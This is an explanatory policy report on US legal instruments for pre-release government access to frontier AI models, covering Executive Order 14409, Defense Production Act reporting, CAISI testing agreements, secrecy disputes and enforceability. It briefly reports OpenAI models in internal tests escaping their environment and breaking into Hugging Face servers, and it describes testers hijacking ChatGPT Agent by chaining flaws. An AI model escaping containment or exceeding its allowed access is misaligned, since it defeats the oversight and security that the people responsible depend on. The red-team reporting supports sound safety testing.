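# Voluntary access to frontier AI models: executive action, statute and what can be enforced

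## What executive orders, statutes and voluntary agreements can each require

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a few companies build them. Governments increasingly want to examine these models before customers get them, largely because a model that is good at finding flaws in software is useful to attackers as well as defenders. This is usually called pre-release access. A government can set up a voluntary access scheme, which invites developers to submit their models but places no legal duty on them to accept, or a legislature can pass a statute, a law that places duties and penalties directly on firms.

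The US federal government has mostly requested access to frontier AI models rather than required it. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers of the most advanced models to let federal agencies examine them before wider release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of formal licensing. California, New York and the European Union have passed binding laws. A developer's obligations therefore depend on the legal instrument behind a government's request. This section starts with the executive order because its reach is easy to overestimate.

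### The reach of an executive order

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute gives a general definition of the term, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though nobody seriously disputes that they have it. *Executive Orders* (Richards 2021), a primer for Congress, traces the practice to George Washington, who asked his department heads for a clear account of their affairs. Many orders are still directed at the government itself. Trump's June 2026 order consists largely of tasks for agencies, each with a deadline. The Treasury and its partners had until 2 July to form a clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency and others had until 1 August to develop a classified process for benchmarking models.

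Agencies follow such instructions because the president heads the executive branch. A private company does not work for the president, so an order can change its legal position only if the president has a power that covers the company. Richards explains that this power must come from Congress or from Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's own powers. Congress normally delegates power by statute beforehand, but it can also ratify an order afterwards, in rare cases just by leaving it in place.

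The leading case on these limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, steelworkers gave notice of a nationwide strike. President Harry Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defence, and a few hours before the strike was due to begin he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. Truman's lawyers argued that the power to seize the mills came from the president's combined constitutional powers, including his command of the armed forces, rather than from a statute.

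The Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found no authority for the seizure in either. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected emergency seizures as a way to settle labour disputes. The president's military command did not extend to taking private property to keep production going, which Black saw as a job for lawmakers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already allowed seizure under certain conditions, but the government thought its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

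Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and added a way of sorting presidential acts that courts still use. A president has the most authority when acting with authorisation from Congress, and anyone who challenges such an act carries a heavy burden. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, Jackson saw a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on abstract theory. A president has the least authority when acting against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had set out three other procedures and Truman had used none of them.

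Jackson's scheme offers a rough guide to executive orders on AI. An order compelling developers to hand over models without statutory backing would fall within his "zone of twilight" at best. The order would be on much safer legal ground if Congress had already given the president a power to inspect or to demand information, and the dispute would then be about the scope of that power.

Even a valid executive order provides no funding, so agencies must carry out the June 2026 order from existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how they would pay for some of the new work. An order is also easy to undo, because a later president can generally revoke it and Congress can cancel its legal effect if it rests on delegated power. Courts can intervene too, but the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies make decisions, does not let them review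 the president's own actions directly. A company that objects will therefore normally challenge what an agency does to carry out the order.

### Seven instruments and four questions

A government has several ways to get what it wants from a developer that fall between a polite request and a statute. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who has a duty, what exactly the duty requires, who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer refuses.

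| Instrument | Who owes a duty | What they owe | Who checks | What follows refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody has to | No legal penalty |
| Public pledge | The firm, by its own word | Whatever it announced, often in loose terms | Journalists, researchers, customers | Chiefly bad publicity |
| Signed agreement | The parties, as far as the text binds them | The access or information described in the text | The agency that signed | Usually the end of the arrangement |
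| Contract condition | A firm that sells to the government | The terms of the purchase | The agency that buys | Loss of the contract, sometimes a claim for money |
| Agency rule | Every firm that meets the rule's criteria | Reports, records or conduct | The agency | Penalties, if a statute provides them |
| Company-specific order | The firm named in it | A particular act, or an end to one | The agency that issued it | Penalties under the statute behind the order |
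| Statute | Every firm within the legal definition | The duties in the text | The regulator or prosecutor named in it | Fines, court orders or other penalties |

An executive order has no row of its own because it works through the other instruments. A president can use one to make a request, as Trump did in June 2026, or to have an agency write a rule, as President Joe Biden did in 2023. The consequences for a firm depend on the resulting request or rule, however forcefully the order is worded.

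Signed agreements resemble law and are often more exact than pledges, but they place no obligations on developers that have not signed them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, made agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover all frontier developers and made no provision for telling the public about the testing. Conditions in government contracts similarly bind only companies that want the government's business.

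Both rules and company-specific orders must be authorized by statute. An agency writing a rule for a whole industry normally publishes a draft and invites comments, a process that can last many months, whereas an order to one company can take effect at once. In 2026 the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect firms' compliance with the voluntary scheme. Congress could also legislate, and the Service's briefing lists a House bill that would mandate evaluation of certain models before deployment, but it was still a proposal in July 2026.

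### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, did bind private developers, because it drew on the Defense Production Act, which Truman's lawyers had found too slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president can use the Act mainly to require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, and to offer loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. A less familiar provision lets the president obtain reports and records from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

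Section 4.2 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large models with wide application that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not yet exist, so Biden added a test based on computing power. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (the elementary calculations that a chip performs), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

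Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, whether or not they trained models themselves. The order covered clusters in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a model. Real training would take longer because clusters run below their theoretical maximum.

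Developers had to report three kinds of information to the government on an ongoing basis:

- their current and planned training activities, with the physical and cyber protections around them;
- who owned and held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and how the company protected them;
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and any measures the company had taken in response.

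NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could replicate itself. Section 4.2 required companies to report these results, but it did not give officials access to the model itself or let them delay a release.

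The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs the Commerce Department's export controls, was responsible for checking compliance. On 26 January 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, it sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any acquisition of a large computing cluster, that they had carried out or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

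The rule was detailed but narrow. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. It noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the threshold for models. But refusal would have had serious consequences for the few companies affected. The law firm Hinckley Allen warned clients that failure to comply carried a risk of civil and criminal penalties, which do not follow from breaking a pledge or declining an invitation alone.

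The order's weaker point was its fit with the statute's purpose. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to keep industry ready to supply the national defence, while Biden's order dealt with AI safety much more broadly. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were building AI into their products, so the government had to know who was developing powerful models, how reliable the models were and how well their owners protected them. It added that the country had to prepare for hostile use of such models. This argument applies fairly directly to the security of model weights, but less directly to some of the test results. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also noted Biden's reliance on a Cold War-era law for testing and reporting requirements. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

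BIS did not issue a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) only as a proposal. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. The Defense Production Act remained law, but Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to use it to require these reports.

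A later president could give that instruction again, provided the Act is still in force. The information power behind Biden's reporting duty is not among the few permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, so it will expire with most of the Act unless Congress renews it. Expiry was due on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved it to 11 December 2026. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) confirms that the version the House passed on 1 September kept the extension, and the bill became law the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A separate bill would renew the Act until 2031. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but in mid-August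 it still had no counterpart in the Senate.

### From the 2023 pledges to the order of June 2026

Federal policy has moved back and forth between these instruments. In July 2023 seven developers made public commitments at the White House, including one to test their models before release. Three months later Order 14110 added a binding duty to report, and NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI then added access to the models themselves, with the companies' consent. The binding duty ended in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* recounts that Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, in April 2026, and that several large companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed in May, before the June order, to give the government access to their models.

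The 2026 order thus goes further than Biden's, since it seeks access to the model and not only a report about it, but participation is voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore that the order itself imposes no obligation on developers.

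Lawyers and policy analysts have concentrated on the fourth. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, went further in August 2026 and argued that the administration's steps since April together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step creates one. The clause does not refute that argument, because it limits only what officials can do under Order 14409, and they hold other powers, for example over exports and government purchasing.

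## How the United States voluntary access scheme works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, about a page long, sets up the access scheme. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to work out the details, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department. They met the deadline, but the White House has kept the resulting framework secret. The order is therefore the firmest evidence of how the scheme works, though press reports and court papers supply some of the missing details.

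### The steps in the order

For a developer that chooses to take part, the scheme runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the Director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days.
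4. The developer and the government together choose trusted partners, organisations that get the model before general release.
5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order contains no rules for this step.

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers can compare models. This one covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so under the order's wording a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be covered only if it was also strong enough at cyber tasks. The tasks are not public. The threshold score is classified too, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company whose model is near the threshold has to ask whether it is covered.

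The Director of the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models the scheme covers. The Director must consult the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The Director does not need their agreement. The Commerce Department has no named part in the decision, even though it houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and officials had to consult it when they designed the scheme.

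### When the 30 days run

Many news reports place the 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) describes the order as asking companies to share new models with the government before the public gets them, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, has developers submitting models up to 30 days "prior to their public release". The order counts back from an earlier date: the day on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". (The word "other" implies that the government is itself one of the trusted partners.)

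The government could have access to a model for much longer than 30 days before the public does, because the order fixes no interval between release to partners and release to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a group of banks and utilities access to a model on 1 March. Under the order, it could give the government access from 30 January. Ordinary customers might get the model in April, or in June.

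Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the final text of the order. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. They can warn the developer or ask it to wait, but section 3 gives them no power to delay a release.

### What trusted partners are for

A model that finds software flaws quickly is most useful to defenders if they get it before attackers do, because a bank or power company can then find and repair weaknesses in its own systems first. The order's stated purpose for early access is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order has no criteria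 for choosing one hospital or bank over another.

The White House applied the same reasoning to GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities it launched on 14 July. The clearinghouse, which is also voluntary, collects reports of flaws, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the distribution of patches. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing for records on both programmes. Its *Complaint* (2026) notes that the clearinghouse's information-sharing appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share cyber threat information. Congress has to keep renewing that law, and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

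### Protections for developers and the licensing clause

An unreleased frontier model is among the most valuable things its developer owns, so giving officials access to it is risky. The order makes government access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, permitted uses, nondisclosure and insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access will steal or leak the model. It leaves the content of these requirements to the framework. The order also uses only the word "access", which could mean anything from queries over a secure connection to a copy of the model's weights on a government machine.

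Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, denies anyone a right to enforce the order, including these protections, in court against the government or its officials. A developer whose model leaked from an agency could not sue under the order alone. It would need a signed agreement with enforceable terms, or have to rely on existing law, such as trade secret law.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing, and it is the administration's main assurance that participation is voluntary. If an agency tried to make the 30-day review a condition of release, it could not claim that the order authorised this, and a company challenging the agency could cite the clause. The White House gave a similar assurance in a social media post on the day of signing, quoted by PBS: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

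Section 5(a), however, expressly preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models.

### The testing agreements beneath the order

The government was already testing frontier models before the order. CAISI has done so under signed agreements since it was the US AI Safety Institute. On 29 August 2024 its parent agency, NIST, announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would test the companies' new models, work with them on ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

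On 5 May 2026 NIST added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also says that the parties had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

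Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards normally make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Many of these evaluators belong to the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the NSA, ten national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 the group had participants from more than ten agencies. The participants examine what models can do in nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security, critical infrastructure and conventional military matters. CAISI's testing covers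 more kinds of danger than the order's benchmark.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives one of the fuller accounts of such testing. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's staff studied how the system was built and later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws. At first they thought the product's defences made these useless to an attacker, but they then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It gave still more access to Britain's AI Security Institute, which worked on safeguards against biological misuse and received unreleased prototypes of them, model versions without certain guardrails, and internal policy guidance. This is the developer's own account, and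 companies have reason to publicise their successes, but it does show that outside testers with good access can find serious flaws that a developer has missed.

The agreements are not public. A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency was withholding the 2024 memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how early a developer has to share a model, which versions it has to share, or on what terms either side can end the agreement.

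### The framework of August 2026

Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director circulated a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. Axios also reported that the three companies had commented on a draft. But on the day of the briefing, Semafor wrote that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. The three companies may have seen an earlier draft but not the finished text.

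On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, staff from several large developers and some smaller ones went through it with officials at the White House.

People briefed on those meetings described parts of the framework to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source (its developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It does not restrict open models already released. Officials from several offices would review the models, and they encouraged companies to send versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to launch.

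This reported definition differs from the order's, which considers only cyber capability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. The framework seems wider because national security risks could include biological weapons, but narrower because it excludes open models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this exclusion leaves out the Chinese open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over those companies anyway, but the exclusion also applies to American developers of open models.

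Another reported term doesn't make clear whose employees it covers. During the review, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff, which would be a significant restriction because companies use unreleased models heavily in their own work. But the order's requirements on insider risk concern the access that developers give to the government, so the limit may apply to government employees instead. The published text would show which reading is correct.

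### The freedom of information case

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for that text with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It sued all four on 1 September. The Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency fails to produce them, though agencies may withhold material that falls under one of nine exemptions. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, including its fear that officials could use their discretion to favour some companies and punish others.

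By mid-September the government had released 132 pages. The group shared them with the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to four subjects: the framework's text, the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programmes.

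On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found on these subjects. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index, a list that describes each record without revealing its contents. There are 30 records, totalling 60 pages:

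- The framework itself runs to seven pages and bears the date 31 July 2026. The government claims exemptions for national security, for information that another statute protects, and for internal deliberations and legal advice.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated 24 May, is the only record that the government offered on legal authority. It claims the exemption for deliberations and legal advice.
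- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers, written between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Here the government relies on national security, statutory protection and commercial confidentiality.

The description of the messages is the best public evidence of how developers and the government jointly choose partners. The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. It appears that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which of them to clear. Officials were already clearing partners more than five weeks before the written framework was finished, and they continued afterwards.

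The refusal seems hard to reconcile with officials' earlier statements. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August the White House official defended keeping the framework private by telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The exemption for internal deliberations also seems ill-suited to a finished document that officials had discussed with outside companies. The court would have to decide these questions, and it may well defer to the government on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

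### Which firms take part and which models the government has seen

The government has published no list of participants. Nolan reports that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement, but there is no public record of any of them signing it. A company that agreed at the meeting may not have submitted any particular model to the scheme.

News reports link several models to some form of government review. Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Officials also worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, but only after both models had come out. All of this happened before the framework was complete. Protect Democracy alleges, on information and belief, that OpenAI privately agreed in late June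 to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted.

Some of the same companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the end of September, after a roundtable with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Signing this pledge does not make a company part of the access scheme.

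| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | At the 4 August meeting | Signed the September pledge | Models it has worked on with the US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Yes | Yes | Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after release |
| Google | May 2026 | Yes | Yes | 3.5 Flash Cyber |
| Meta | No announcement | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Yes | Not on the list of signatories | None reported |
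| Nvidia | No announcement | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5.6 |
| xAI | May 2026 | No report of it | Yes | None reported |

The last column is certainly incomplete, because CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by May and neither it nor the developers have named most of the models involved.

### CAISI's independence

For a time, CAISI's reports gave the public some information about this testing. In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Some of their colleagues thought the order assigned a new group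 to do work that CAISI already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the centre was still not publishing them.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, according to the same report, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with Commerce.

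ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, cites two former officials who described a looser arrangement. They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. The administration had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

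Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings that embarrassed the AI industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but without published reports, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if someone did.

### Secrecy and its critics

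Officials' case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A published list of tasks and scores could reveal to hostile governments which capabilities the NSA worries about, and would let a developer tune a model to land just under the threshold. There is also a reasonable case for protecting the customer lists, which contain commercial information and could show attackers which hospitals or utilities have early access to powerful tools. Protect Democracy wants the names of participants but does not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold.

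Most of the dispute is about the rules of procedure. On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, especially while Congress was considering its own legislation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling".

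Protect Democracy also draws on an incident in July, when OpenAI models in internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts of what went wrong. Safety researchers now working on this kind of failure cannot find out whether the government's reviewers test for it. The example shows that investigators can publish a good deal about a serious security failure soon after it happens, though it does not prove that every government test could be public.

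Other critics worry about competition. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to edit the rules, while smaller and open-source companies were mostly left out of the discussions. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that this gives the large firms a head start. They can plan launches around the rules, while a company that has never seen the rules can hardly judge whether to opt in. The argument is weaker if the framework covers only closed models at the frontier, because most small developers would then avoid the review and any delay it causes. They could still lose business if customers come to treat a government review as a mark of quality that open models cannot obtain.

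The NSA's role has drawn criticism even from people who like the scheme. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction" but that he was concerned about how vaguely it describes the agency's choice of models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a given model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. A mistake could let a dangerous model miss the review or send a harmless one through it unnecessarily.

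The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit institutions that do technical work for the government under long-term contracts. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal officials would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use after an outside assessment.

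This would give the scheme a second technical opinion without making the benchmark public, though it would take time and money. It would do less to make the assessors independent of the government, because the centres depend on federal contracts and already work for the agencies that run the benchmark. The Federation's other proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small utility could then see whether it qualified, without NIST having to disclose the benchmark or name any partner.

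## What can be enforced when a developer refuses or breaks a promise

A developer that ignores the access scheme breaks no law. It can face legal claims, however, if it has signed an agreement with an agency, advertised that the government has tested its models, or sold shares to investors who rely on its statements about safety. Even then, those claims often belong to customers or shareholders, who would usually get money or an order to stop misleading the public. Officials who want the model itself would find it hard to get a court to order the developer to provide it.

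### A developer that never joins

A company that builds a model likely to pass the NSA's threshold and releases it without contacting the government would break no promise, because it has made none. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 describes what developers "would be able to" do, which is the wording of an offer. Section 5(c) bars enforcing the order in court, and that bar also protects "any other person", so a rival developer or a hospital could not use the order to sue the company.

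The likely consequences of staying out are commercial. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by lawyers at Skadden, finds no penalties for non-participation but warns that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Officials would need a separate legal power to restrict a company's exports or its sales to agencies.

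### A developer that joins and then withholds a model

Joining may create very little legal duty. To win a breach of contract claim, the government would normally have to show that both sides intended to be legally bound, that the terms were definite, that each side gave something in return for the other's promise, and that the official who agreed had authority to commit the United States. An oral agreement at a White House meeting would probably fail on several of these points. A contract that only repeated the order's 30-day maximum would still let the developer offer very little.

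The signed testing agreements with CAISI are better candidates for enforcement. But those with Anthropic and OpenAI were still memoranda of understanding (MOUs) after they were renegotiated. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that they "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) said that a company would face penalties for violating California's proposed AI safety law but not for violating a voluntary memorandum.

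That is right about penalties, but a memorandum can still be a contract. Courts look at the text rather than the title, and a memorandum may be enforceable if it makes definite promises and shows an intention to be bound. Many government memoranda, however, state that they create no legal obligations. CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so it is unclear which kind they are. NIST wrote in its announcements of the 2024 and 2026 agreements that they "enable" collaboration and evaluation. That word fits a permissive document better than a binding one, although a press release is weak evidence of an agreement's terms.

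A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, has a firmer legal basis. Congress created CRADAs in the 1980s so that federal laboratories could work with companies. Both sides can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the partner. The statute also has rules on inventions and confidential information. The parties normally sign a detailed statement of work, so a developer that promised a particular model in it and then withheld that model would probably be in breach.

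The developer could often avoid a breach by ending the agreement first. Such agreements commonly allow either side to terminate on written notice, often of 30 or 60 days, though confidentiality duties usually continue afterwards. With a 30-day notice period, a company that gave notice on 1 March could withhold any model it finished in April.

If the developer broke a binding agreement without terminating it, the government could sue for damages or for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. An agency that had been getting free access to a model would struggle to calculate damages for losing it. Specific performance is more suitable in principle, because courts grant it when money is an inadequate substitute, and an unreleased model has no equivalent on the market. But a judge would need terms precise enough to enforce, including which version the developer had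 to provide, which safeguards it had to remove and how long access had to last. The developer could also easily release the model before the case ended. To stop the release, the government would need a further promise from the developer to wait until testing was complete.

In practice, the agency's main response would be to end or renegotiate the arrangement. This puts some pressure on the developer, which would lose the free expertise of testers who have found serious flaws in its products, but the government would still lack access to the model.

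### A developer that breaks a public promise

A developer's pledge to the public is rarely a contract, because nobody has given anything in return for it. The developer can still be liable if the pledge misleads people who buy its products or shares. What must be proved depends on the type of legal claim.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Who can bring it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
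| Deception under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | A statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning that it could affect the consumer's choices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An order to stop; fines mostly for breaking an earlier order or a rule |
| Deception under Florida law | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to the consumer's detriment | The state attorney general, among others | Court orders; up to $10,000 for each wilful violation |
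| Securities fraud under Rule 10b-5 | A material misstatement or misleading half-truth, made knowingly or recklessly, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities; investors must also show that they relied on it and that it caused their loss | Investors, or the Securities and Exchange Commission | Damages or penalties |
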